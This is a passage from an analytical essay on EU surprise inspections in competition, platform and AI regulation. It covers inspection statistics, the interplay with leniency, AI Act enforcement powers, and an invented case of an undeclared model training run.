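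The Commission also calculated that X's staff spent only 53 to 79 seconds on average reviewing each application for a "verified" badge. Outsiders could hardly have measured this, so the figure presumably came from X's own information. The Commission can therefore obtain damaging internal facts through a request for information, at least if the firm has no good way to withhold or falsify them.

Enforcement of the DMA has taken a similar course. Mondaq's *Digital Markets Act (DMA)* describes six non-compliance investigations opened in 2024, along with regulatory dialogue and workshops with the gatekeepers. Two investigations ended in fines in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Digital Markets Act ramps up investigations into cloud and search practices*. One was about "anti-steering" (preventing businesses from directing customers to offers elsewhere) and the other was about consumers'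 choices over their personal data. Much of the evidence in such cases is probably in the platform's terms and on its users' screens.

Documents and outside tests have been enough partly because the DSA and the DMA make platforms produce evidence about themselves. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess their risks, and the DMA requires gatekeepers to submit compliance reports and an audited description of how they profile consumers. Cartel members have no similar duty to report on their cartel. Many of the suspected infringements by platforms have also been visible to any user, unlike price agreements, which the participants keep secret.

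The Commission may still need to visit a platform, since it may have begun with the cases that were easiest to prove from outside. It called X's infringements "self-explanatory", and Fabbri suggests that proving a harder claim, such as that TikTok's feed is addictive, may require tools the Commission did not use against X.

### Whether to visit a firm whose evidence is software

A visit is most useful for finding out what people inside the firm knew. Outside tests may show that a feed keeps teenagers watching late at night, but not whether the firm's researchers had warned about it or why a manager rejected a safer version. The answers would be in messages, presentations and unpublished studies, much like the evidence in a cartel case. Inspectors who arrive unannounced can also choose which engineer explains the system, and look at it before anyone has prepared a demonstration. If the Commission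 sends a letter instead, the firm can make that choice and decide which version of the code the Commission sees.

Surprise inspections may also secure evidence that would otherwise be lost. Software companies constantly replace code and often delete logs automatically. An order to keep documents can stop routine deletion, but it won't stop someone who is determined to hide a document.

The main objection to on-site inspection is that the software may not be on the premises. A platform's European office may house lawyers and sales staff while its engineers work in California or China, and the judges in *Nuctech* have yet to decide how much data an office must fetch from abroad. An order under Article 72 avoids part of this problem because the Commission addresses it to the company that provides the service rather than to staff at the local office.

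Inspectors also have little time on site. A large ranking system may combine many models and billions of data points, and its behaviour may differ between countries or from one week to the next. In four days, inspectors can copy the code but can hardly test it properly. Experts with remote access for several months could change one input at a time and observe the effect. Outsiders can also sometimes repeat tests of a public service. Fabbri observes that researchers without confidential information could in principle have reached most of the Commission's results about X, which makes those results harder for a platform to dismiss.

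A search of a platform may also expose far more people than a search of a factory. A platform's databases can contain private messages and browsing histories from millions of users who have nothing to do with the case. The Commission would need to strictly limit what it copied, and a court would probably judge bulk copying more severely than the copying of a few employees' hard drives in *Nexans*. This objection is weaker for a search limited to the staff's own messages and studies.

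These arguments favour remote access for learning how a system behaves and a surprise visit for learning what its makers knew. A case about an addictive feed would probably need both, and the visit should come first. If the Commission began by demanding access to the recommendation algorithm, the platform would learn which feature was under suspicion before inspectors arrived.

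## How often inspections happen, what they yield and how firms prepare

The Commission doesn't seem to have inspected any platform under the DSA or the DMA, but European competition authorities together carry out several dozen surprise inspections a year. It is much less clear how often these inspections produce usable evidence, because the available statistics cover cases that ended in a decision and not those that authorities dropped.

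### Counting the inspections

The Commission does not appear to publish a yearly count of its inspections. The closest substitutes are counts by law firms, which also include inspections by national authorities. Covington's *Dawn Raids in the EU Are Back in Full Swing* (2021) found 24 inspections in 2020, when the pandemic restricted travel, and 40 in 2021. The editions of White & Case's *Dawn Raid Analysis Quarterly* for 2024 give 12, 17, 8 and 17 inspections for the four quarters of that year, and 14, 15, 12 and 19 for the same quarters of 2023.

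| Period | Inspections in Europe | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | Covington |
| 2021 | 40 | Covington |
| First half of 2022 | 30 | White & Case |
| 2023 | About 60 | White & Case (sum of the quarters) |
| 2024 | 54 to 57 | White & Case (sum of the quarters) |

The range for 2024 reflects a revision. A year after reporting 17 inspections for the second quarter, White & Case put the number at 20. The firm also added the Czech authority to its statistics in late 2024, and Covington may have counted differently, so part of the rise since 2021 could be an effect of method. The fall and recovery are real, though. Van de Walle and Bonine (2023), in *Dawn Raids: The “New Normal” Since the Pandemic*, describe a two-year break in the Commission's inspections and a return to earlier levels by November 2023. (Both are lawyers at Jones Day, which defends companies in such cases.)

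The Commission accounts for a small part of these totals. Allen & Overy's *Dawn raids bounce back, international cooperation flourishes* lists seven sectors that the Commission inspected in 2023: energy drinks, fashion, synthetic turf, cardiovascular devices, online food delivery, fragrances and construction chemicals. For 2024, A&O Shearman's *Surge in dawn raid activity signals stricter antitrust scrutiny* mentions tyres, financial derivatives and data centre construction. In October 2025 the Commission inspected makers of flu vaccines and ski equipment, according to White & Case. These lists are probably incomplete, but seven out of about 60 is consistent with the Commission's share of decisions prohibiting an infringement. It adopted 127 such decisions from 2007 to 2022, while national authorities adopted 931 under the same EU rules, according to the *Support Study for the Evaluation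 of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004* (Steppe, Devroe and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the Commission.

Some national authorities inspect more often than the Commission. Romania's authority carried out 21 inspections in 2025 (MLex, *Romania's antitrust authority conducted record number of dawn raids in 2025*, 2026), about twice as many as Covington counted there in 2021. Germany's authority reported four of its own and helped other authorities with six more (MLex, *Total German cartel fines reached 18 million euros*, 2026). Germany has a far larger economy, so the difference probably reflects how the two authorities work more than how many cartels each country has.

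The number of inspections also differs from the number of cases. Romania opened only 14 new investigations in 2025, according to bpv Grigorescu's *Overview of the Romanian Competition Council's Activity in 2025*, so some of its 21 inspections must have belonged to older cases or shared a case with another inspection. A single operation can also cover many firms, like the French raids on 56 construction firms in 1985.

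The OECD, whose database covers about 50 jurisdictions, including some outside Europe, reports that inspections declined between 2015 and 2024. The European figures since 2021 therefore show a recovery from the pandemic, not necessarily growth over the decade.

### How long a case takes and how it ends

Steppe and colleagues examined 215 decisions that the Commission adopted between May 2004 and December 2022. In 163 of them the Commission prohibited an infringement, and in the other 52 it made the firms' promises legally binding. The table shows how long the prohibition decisions took.

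| How the case began | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's own initiative | 4.2 years | 4.0 years |
| A leniency application | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| A formal complaint | 6.8 years | 7.2 years |

The time is counted from the formal complaint or the first investigative step, whichever came earlier. That step may be an inspection or a written request for information, so the time from inspection to decision is somewhat shorter in some cases. Of the 169 lawyers who gave the researchers an opinion on duration, two thirds thought Commission proceedings generally took too long.

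Cases vary in length and outcome. The Commission inspected Nexans in 2009 and fined it in April 2014. It inspected wood pulp producers in 2021 and closed the case in the summer of 2023 without a fine. Romania's authority took more than four and a half years to drop its investigation of the bank BRD. The Commission inspected food delivery companies in November 2023, according to White & Case, though it may also have visited them earlier. It fined Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million in June 2025.

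Because of this delay, a year's decisions are a poor measure of that year's inspections. The inspections that the Commission could not carry out in 2020 and 2021 should mean fewer decisions around 2024 and 2025. The European Commission's staff working document on its *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) describes four cartel decisions with fines in 2025, compared with an average of six cartel decisions a year in the period that Steppe and colleagues studied. That fits, but it is weak evidence, because the yearly number of prohibition decisions has always varied widely, falling from 14 in 2021 to two in 2022, for example.

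Nobody appears to have published the share of inspections that end in a fine, which would be the obvious measure of yield. Dividing the six cartel decisions a year by the seven sectors inspected in 2023 does not give a reliable estimate, because the two numbers come from different periods, some of the 2023 inspections were not about cartels, and one cartel can lead to several decisions.

### Inspections and confessions

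Most of the cartels the Commission has punished came to light because a member confessed. Of the 112 cartel decisions in the study by Steppe and colleagues, 91 began with a leniency application and 21 with the Commission's own work. According to Van de Walle and Bonine, the European Court of Auditors' *Special Report* (2020) found a higher share, 92%, for cartels investigated between 2010 and 2017. For 2025, A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* counts two out of three.

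Firms can apply for leniency only in cartel cases, so it matters much less in other cases. The *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026), which covers abuse of dominance and other conduct as well as cartels, traces only 11% of enforcement actions in 2025 to a leniency applicant. Complaints led to 32% and the authorities' own initiative to 25%. The origin of 29% is unknown, so the other shares could all be higher.

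In a typical cartel case, then, inspectors have had an insider's account to guide them. The documents they found may have been essential to confirm that account, or they may have added little. No published study seems to separate the documents' contribution from the insider's. *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission's Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019* (Veljanovski, 2023) covers a decade of cartel cases, but only through published decisions that found an infringement. Steppe and colleagues also counted only decisions, so both datasets leave out every inspection that found nothing.

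This can be misleading. Suppose the Commission carries out 50 inspections after a confession, and 40 lead to fines.

- In one version, it also carries out 50 inspections without a confession, and ten lead to fines.
- In another, it carries out only ten inspections without a confession, and all ten lead to fines.

Both versions produce 50 published decisions, 40 of which began with a leniency application. Inspections without a confession succeed 20% of the time in the first version and always in the second, but a researcher who has only the decisions cannot tell the two versions apart.

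In the study by Steppe and colleagues, firms settled in 36 of the 91 cases that began with leniency, or 40%. A firm that settles admits its part in the cartel and has its fine reduced by 10%. There were 40 settlements in the study, which leaves four among the 21 own-initiative cases, or 19%. Firms may be readier to fight when no member of the cartel has confessed, perhaps because the evidence is weaker. But with only 21 own-initiative cases, a few different decisions would change the result, and settlements have existed only since 2008.

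Van de Walle and Bonine argue that inspections have become less productive as leniency applications have declined. Without an insider, the Commission knows less when it orders an inspection and is more likely to close the case. They cite two investigations, into wood pulp and water infrastructure, that the Commission closed in the summer of 2023 after inspections. Their explanation is plausible, but two cases don't establish a trend, and inspections that followed leniency applications may have failed too.

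It is also uncertain whether leniency applications are still declining. The OECD recorded 383 applications in 2023 across the jurisdictions it tracks, the most since 2016. A&O Shearman quotes Maria Jaspers, the Commission's director for cartels, as calling the volume "healthy". But Mondaq's *Fishing Expedition or Legitimate Dawn Raid* still described a significant reduction in 2025. The Commission has in any case expanded its own detection work, including the screening that led it to Michelin.

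Even with perfect data, the effects of inspections and leniency would be hard to separate because each depends on the other. A cartel member has little reason to confess unless it fears that the authority will find out anyway, and surprise inspections help make that fear realistic. An inspection at one firm may also prompt another to apply for a reduced fine. In its decision, the authority would then credit the confession with evidence that the second firm provided because of the inspection.

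A better study would start with a complete list of inspections, including those that led to no further action. It would record whether the Commission already had a confession, what the inspectors found, and whether the final decision could have stood without it. The Commission has most of this information and could release it some years later without naming the firms. Comparing inspections with and without a prior confession would still be imperfect, because the Commission doesn't choose its targets at random and probably inspects without a confession only where its other evidence is unusually good.

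### How firms prepare

Covington advises companies to have written guidelines for an inspection, to train their staff and to update the guidelines as working habits change, for instance when more people work from home. A response manual of this kind usually assigns tasks in advance:

- Reception staff know whom to call and where to take the inspectors.
- Lawyers are on call.
- IT staff know how to block an account and how to switch off automatic deletion.
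- Employees accompany the inspectors and note what they ask and copy.

Some firms rehearse all this in a mock raid, with outside lawyers playing the inspectors. A firm may find that nobody at reception has the right phone number, or that the only technician who can block an account is on holiday.

This preparation protects a firm's rights and can also help the inspectors. With some training, BRD's representatives might have objected before signing the inspection report. A firm that can quickly find its lawyers' letters is less likely to have them put in the wrong file.

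Training should also cover answering inspectors truthfully. A&O Shearman describes a British managing director who, during an inspection at his company, falsely denied using his personal phone for work. In November 2025 a tribunal authorised the competition authority to search his home.

Other kinds of preparation can serve a legitimate purpose or hide evidence, depending on how a firm uses them.

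| Practice | Legitimate use | Use that removes or hides evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting emails after a fixed period | Reducing storage and meeting privacy rules | Choosing a very short period for the managers who set prices |
| Disappearing messages | Keeping private conversations private | Using them to talk to competitors |
| Marking documents as legal advice | Helping officials to set protected letters aside | Marking ordinary business documents too |
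| Limiting who can open files abroad | Data security | Keeping files that European staff need out of the inspectors' reach |

The timing of a deletion rule helps show whether its purpose is innocent. A rule introduced after a competitor was raided looks suspicious, unlike one that has applied to the whole company for years. Once the inspectors arrive, the firm has to suspend the rule whatever its purpose.

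Disappearing messages are the hardest to deal with. Van de Walle and Bonine point out that privacy rules often prevent employers from monitoring employees' private chats. A company can forbid staff to discuss business on apps that delete messages automatically, but it has few ways of checking whether they obey. If the messages were deleted a month before the inspection, inspectors may never learn that they existed.

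Nobody seems to have measured how preparation affects what inspectors find, and it could help or hinder them. Well-drilled IT staff can give inspectors access within minutes, but a short retention period may mean that relevant emails were deleted long before the inspection. Preparation may also uncover a cartel, if a company's lawyers find suspicious emails while checking its files. The company may then apply for leniency, and the case will be recorded as a confession when it might otherwise have led to an inspection.

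### The cartels that never form

The strongest case for surprise inspections may be that they stop firms from forming cartels. The European Commission says that the work it starts on its own initiative maintains the deterrent effect of competition policy, especially in markets where firms have less incentive to confess. This is plausible but hard to measure, because a manager who decides against calling a competitor leaves no record. A year with few inspections and few fines could mean that firms were behaving well or that the Commission was missing their cartels.

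The pandemic might offer a rough test of whether the threat of inspection deters cartels. If it does, more cartels should have started while inspectors were staying at home. But many of those would take years to come to light, and some would never be found. The pandemic also disrupted supply and demand in ways that could have encouraged collusion or made it harder, so even a clear rise would be difficult to attribute to the pause in inspections.

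## Whether the same powers could be used on AI developers

As with online platforms, a visit to an AI developer could show what its staff knew, but inspectors would have to test its software to learn what it can do. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enter some AI companies' offices under rules that closely resemble those in competition law. This power covers AI products but not the models they run on.

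### Who may enter today

The AI Act, an EU law from 2024, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose AI model is trained software that can perform many different tasks. An AI system is the product people use, such as a chatbot. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises all general-purpose models but only some systems.

| What officials are checking | Who is responsible | May they enter business premises? |
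|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office | The Act lists no such power |
| A system built on a model from the same company or group | AI Office, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and banking | Yes, in the EU |
| A system within a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | Yes, in the EU |
| Most other systems | National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale | Yes, under national procedures |

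The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on AI models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91* (European Commission), it can request documents and information from a model's provider. Under *Article 92* (European Commission), it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can request access to the source code. Neither article mentions entering premises. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an evaluation follows when the information from a request is insufficient, or when the Act's scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk. In the first case, the earlier request has already alerted the provider, so the evaluation is not a surprise.

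The access can still be very extensive. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may include the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The article is about technical access that the provider grants by a deadline, so "infrastructure" probably doesn't include permission to visit a data centre. An implementing regulation can hardly create a power of entry that the Act lacks.

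For AI systems, the power of entry comes from Regulation 2019/1020, a general law on checking products, which expressly allows unannounced on-site inspections in Article 14(4). The original AI Act already gave the AI Office these powers over systems built on the same provider's model, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* shows. But the Act did not specify how Commission officials would use them.

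The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, filled this gap with a new Article 75a. The AI Office now has much the same five powers as competition inspectors when it inspects an operator's business premises in the EU. The rules on police help and on what a national judge may review also closely follow Regulation 1/2003. The AI Office can also order access to an AI system and explanations of it, much as the Commission can for platforms' algorithms.

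The new text differs from competition law in three ways that could matter. It allows remote inspections, which the Commission is still considering for competition cases. It contains no power to search private homes. And although the AI Office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open an investigation, it may use its market surveillance powers, apparently including inspections, before it opens one. However, the judge can ask what the AI Office suspects, so a forced entry without suspicion would be hard to defend.

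These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. No inspection under them appears to have become public by early October.

### The search of X in Paris

French investigators had by then searched an AI company's European office under criminal law. On 3 February 2026, the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit and the gendarmerie searched the Paris premises of X, the social network that carries the chatbot Grok. Europol, the EU's police agency, was present. X already belonged to the same company as xAI, which develops Grok, according to The Irish Times' *French prosecutors raid Elon Musk’s X offices in Paris* (2026).

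The investigation began in January 2025 over suspected abuse of X's algorithms. Prosecutors later extended it to Grok after people used the chatbot to make sexualised images of real people and it produced posts denying the Holocaust. The prosecutor's statement lists seven suspected offences, including complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images and the fraudulent extraction of data (BetaNews, *French authorities summon Elon Musk after raiding X offices*, 2026). X called the allegations baseless and the search "an abusive act of law enforcement theater" (Vandoorne and Haq, *French offices of Elon Musk's X platform raided by Paris cybercrime unit*, 2026).

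The European Commission had opened its own investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act a week earlier, but the officials who entered the building were criminal investigators. They could use criminal law because the suspected harm is already a crime. None of the seven offences concerns failing to test a model or to report a dangerous result, so a prosecutor could not easily use criminal law against a developer suspected only of that.

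### What proposals for checking developers borrow

The proposal that borrowed most from European competition law is now Article 75a. While the member states were negotiating it, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the planned inspection powers as comparable to those in competition law. The National Law Review makes the same comparison about the final text. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, had predicted that the Commission would bring at least some of its habits from competition cases to AI cases, such as its interest in draft documents.

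Researchers who study how governments could verify an international agreement on AI have mostly started instead with the specialised chips that training requires. Their proposals tend to combine chip counts and visits to data centres with technical monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. They usually compare this with nuclear and chemical weapons inspections, but those inspectors mainly check whether a declaration is true, at sites that a state has agreed to open, while competition inspectors search a firm's offices without its agreement for things that nobody has declared. An authority supervising AI developers might need to check declarations and also search for what developers haven't declared.

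### Testing the model part by part

| Part of the European model | Does it work for AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Suspicion before a search | Carries over for searches, but routine checks need separate rules |
| Court review after the inspection | Carries over for ordinary files, but needs change for weights and users' data |
| Copying documents | Carries over for emails and training records, needs change for compute logs and fails for weights |
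| Fines based on turnover | Needs change for developers with little revenue |
| Entry to the firm's premises | Fails outside the EU unless the other country agrees |

The rule that inspectors must already have concrete signs of an infringement suits cases about past conduct. If a former employee reports that managers hid a bad test result, the AI Office has something specific to look for. Complaints, national authorities and companies that build products on the developer's model could also provide grounds for an inspection.

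Requiring suspicion before an inspection works less well for prevention. Customers may notice a cartel's prices, but outsiders may see no sign that a developer is training a dangerous model until it has finished. An authority that always waits for suspicion may therefore come too late. However, dropping the requirement altogether would recreate the unlimited discretion that the European Court of Human Rights rejected in *Colas Est*.

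The German rule on routine entry, which allows visits without suspicion but not searches, offers a way between the two. A similar law for AI could work as follows:

1. It names the places it covers, for example data centres with more than a certain number of AI chips.
2. It gives the visit a single purpose, which is to check the developer's declarations about its training runs.
3. It lists what officials may see: the chips, the electricity meters and a register of large computing jobs that the developer must keep.
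4. It forbids them to open emails or go through files.
5. It selects sites by a fixed schedule or a random draw, so that officials cannot visit one company again and again.

If the register shows half as much computing as the electricity meters suggest, the authority has grounds for suspicion and can order a proper search. As in Germany, it must not use the routine visit to investigate a suspicion it already has. The German constitution does not govern the AI Office's own acts, and the EU courts have not ruled on such a scheme for AI. But the scheme would meet the main objection in *Colas Est*, because the law, rather than the inspector, would determine where, when and how far to look.

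**Review by a judge.** For emails and reports in a company's offices, later review should be enough if it is thorough, as the Court of Justice held in *Imagens Médicas*. The case for prior approval is stronger for chatbot users' conversations, which may reveal a great deal about people who have nothing to do with the investigation, and for the model's weights. A court can order an authority to delete its copy of the weights, but if someone has already stolen them from the authority, the thief can still run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

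Later court review is also slow, and a developer may train and release a new model before the court rules. The delay hurts the company more than the authority, because the implementing regulation lets the Commission urgently order a provider to keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of infringement. A developer might therefore need a fast court hearing more than it needs a warrant.

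Competition inspectors know how to find a message in which a manager tells a colleague to leave something out of a report, and the same method would work at an AI company. Inspectors can also copy training records, such as run settings and test results, though they would need experts to interpret them. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to examine an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, which addresses a weakness of the platform laws.

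Compute logs record which chips ran, when and for which job. Inspectors could use them to find an undeclared training run, but a company writes its own logs and can label a training run as something else. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the logs with evidence that is harder to falsify, such as a cloud provider's invoices or electricity bills. The existing power to copy records covers the logs, but it doesn't oblige developers to keep them in a form that outsiders can check.

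Copying the weights is mostly pointless, because they are a huge list of numbers from which a reader can learn little. To find out what the model can do, officials have to run it, and Article 92 lets them do this on the developer's own machines, without the risk of holding a copy. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access, so that the provider cannot see what officials are testing. This preserves some surprise, even though the written request has already alerted the provider.

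A provider that supplies a model for evaluation might supply a safer version than the one its customers use, and a surprise visit could help detect this. Inspectors could have an engineer calculate a digital fingerprint of the model in use, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model they had tested. The visit would take only a few hours, even if the tests took a few months, and the weights would stay in the building.

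For models, the AI Act sets the same maximum fine for refusing access as for breaking the rules, whereas competition law sets different maximums for obstruction and infringement. The maximum under the AI Act is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion for either. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) therefore advises companies to prepare for requests and to check the accuracy of their answers.

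The rules for systems are less consistent. A company can be fined up to 3% of its turnover for disobeying an inspection decision, but at most 1% for giving a misleading answer to a request for information, so one with something to hide may face a smaller fine for lying than for refusing to comply.

The biggest difficulty is with developers that have raised billions from investors but sell almost nothing. For fines concerning AI systems, the maximum for small companies and start-ups is the lower of the percentage of turnover and the fixed amount, and the July amendments extended this to somewhat larger firms for most fines. If a laboratory has no revenue, 3% of turnover is zero, and so is a daily penalty of 5%. The rule exists to protect small businesses, but a laboratory with 100 employees and a very large training budget could also qualify. A ceiling based on spending on computing power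 would suit such companies better. For now, the threat of having a product kept off the European market probably deters them more than a fine does.

**Premises abroad.** The AI Act applies to providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but the inspection power in Article 75a covers only premises "located in the Union". If a developer trains its models in Texas, inspectors cannot enter the data centre without American consent. They may be able to obtain data through a European office, but the courts have yet to settle how much in the *Nuctech* case. The text doesn't state whether a remote inspection may reach a server outside the EU. If it may, the AI Office could inspect anything accessible by login without entering the premises, and a foreign government might object, as China has done.

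### An invented case in Dublin

The following company and events are invented. Quillmark, based in California, sells a chatbot in Europe. Its Dublin office has 60 employees, mostly in sales and legal work, plus a few engineers who keep the chatbot running. All of Quillmark's servers are in the United States. A former employee tells the AI Office that Quillmark trained a new model in the spring on 10,000 rented chips and never declared it.

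Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, or once the provider knows that it will. Such models count as potentially posing a systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate other models, for example because of their capabilities or number of users. The AI Office estimates Quillmark's total from the informant's figures:

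- 10,000 chips, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second
- used at 40% of that speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data
- for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds

Multiplying these gives about 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over the threshold. If the chips ran at 35% of their speed, the total would be 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and Quillmark might have had nothing to declare. The estimate is a good reason to investigate, but it is far from proof that Quillmark crossed the threshold.

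Quillmark could also defend itself by calling the new model an experiment, since the recital quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release. This defence fits awkwardly with a duty to notify that can arise during training, and the case might depend on whether Quillmark meant to release the model.

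Under present law, the AI Office could not enter the Dublin office over this suspicion. The duty to notify concerns a model, so the AI Office would have to send a letter. It could not pretend to inspect the chatbot to look for the training run, because *Deutsche Bahn* forbids using one inspection as cover for another. Suppose instead that the EU had extended Article 75a to models, and inspectors arrived in Dublin, with a warrant if Irish law required one.

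| What inspectors want | Could they get it on day one? |
|---|---|
| Emails and chats of the Dublin staff | Yes, including those on American servers that the staff open every day |
| Sales plans for the new model | Yes, if the Dublin team has them |
| Explanations from employees | Yes, about facts, but the researchers who trained the model are in California |
| Invoices for the rented chips | Only if the Dublin accounts can open the finance system |
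| Logs of the training run | Probably not, unless a Dublin engineer has access |
| The weights | No, and inspectors would have no good reason to copy them |
| A look at the chips and electricity meters | No, because the data centre is in the United States |
| An assessment of what the model can do | No, because testing takes weeks or months |

The sales plans may be the most useful evidence. A presentation in which Quillmark promises European customers the new model by September would undermine the claim that the model was a research experiment. An invoice would show that Quillmark had rented 10,000 chips, but not that it had used them all for one model. It might have divided them among dozens of small experiments or used them to serve customers. Inspectors would still need a log or a message that connects the chips to a single run.

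Staff at Quillmark's Dublin office would have called California by lunchtime, and anyone there who wanted to delete the logs would have the rest of the day to do it with no inspector present. In a European cartel case, the Commission would have visited every important office at the same time. Here it could only order the company to keep its records, demand the logs in writing and request access to the model. If the company refused, the AI Office would still not have the logs, though it could fine the company and perhaps keep the model off the European market.

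### The arguments for and against borrowing the model

The best argument for surprise inspections is that AI regulation depends heavily on developers' own reports. A developer decides which tests to run, writes up the results and tells the authority when a model has crossed the threshold. If nobody can check those reports, an honest company bears costs that a dishonest one avoids. A surprise visit is one of the few ways to find the first draft of a report as well as the final version. The EU has already accepted this argument for chatbots, so it is hard to see why the AI Office may enter a company's premises to check a chatbot but not the model inside it.

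The best argument against using these powers on AI developers is that the evidence would often be outside Europe. The largest developers are mostly American or Chinese, and a raid on a European sales office could alert the company without reaching the people, logs or machines that matter. Cartel inspectors also usually have a confession to guide them. An AI developer that breaks a rule alone has no accomplice to report it, so the authority would depend on employees willing to risk their careers. Finally, inspectors need the technical expertise to understand what they find. The July amendments call for enough permanent staff with such expertise at the AI Office, but leave funding to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

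Distance is a serious problem, but much less so for a developer that trains its models in Europe, and it would shrink if the United States allowed joint inspections. Even a sales office may hold a launch plan that contradicts what head office told the regulator. The lack of insiders is easier to address, because a legislature can offer leniency to companies that report their own breaches and protect employees who speak up, though neither measure would give European inspectors access to data centres in the United States.
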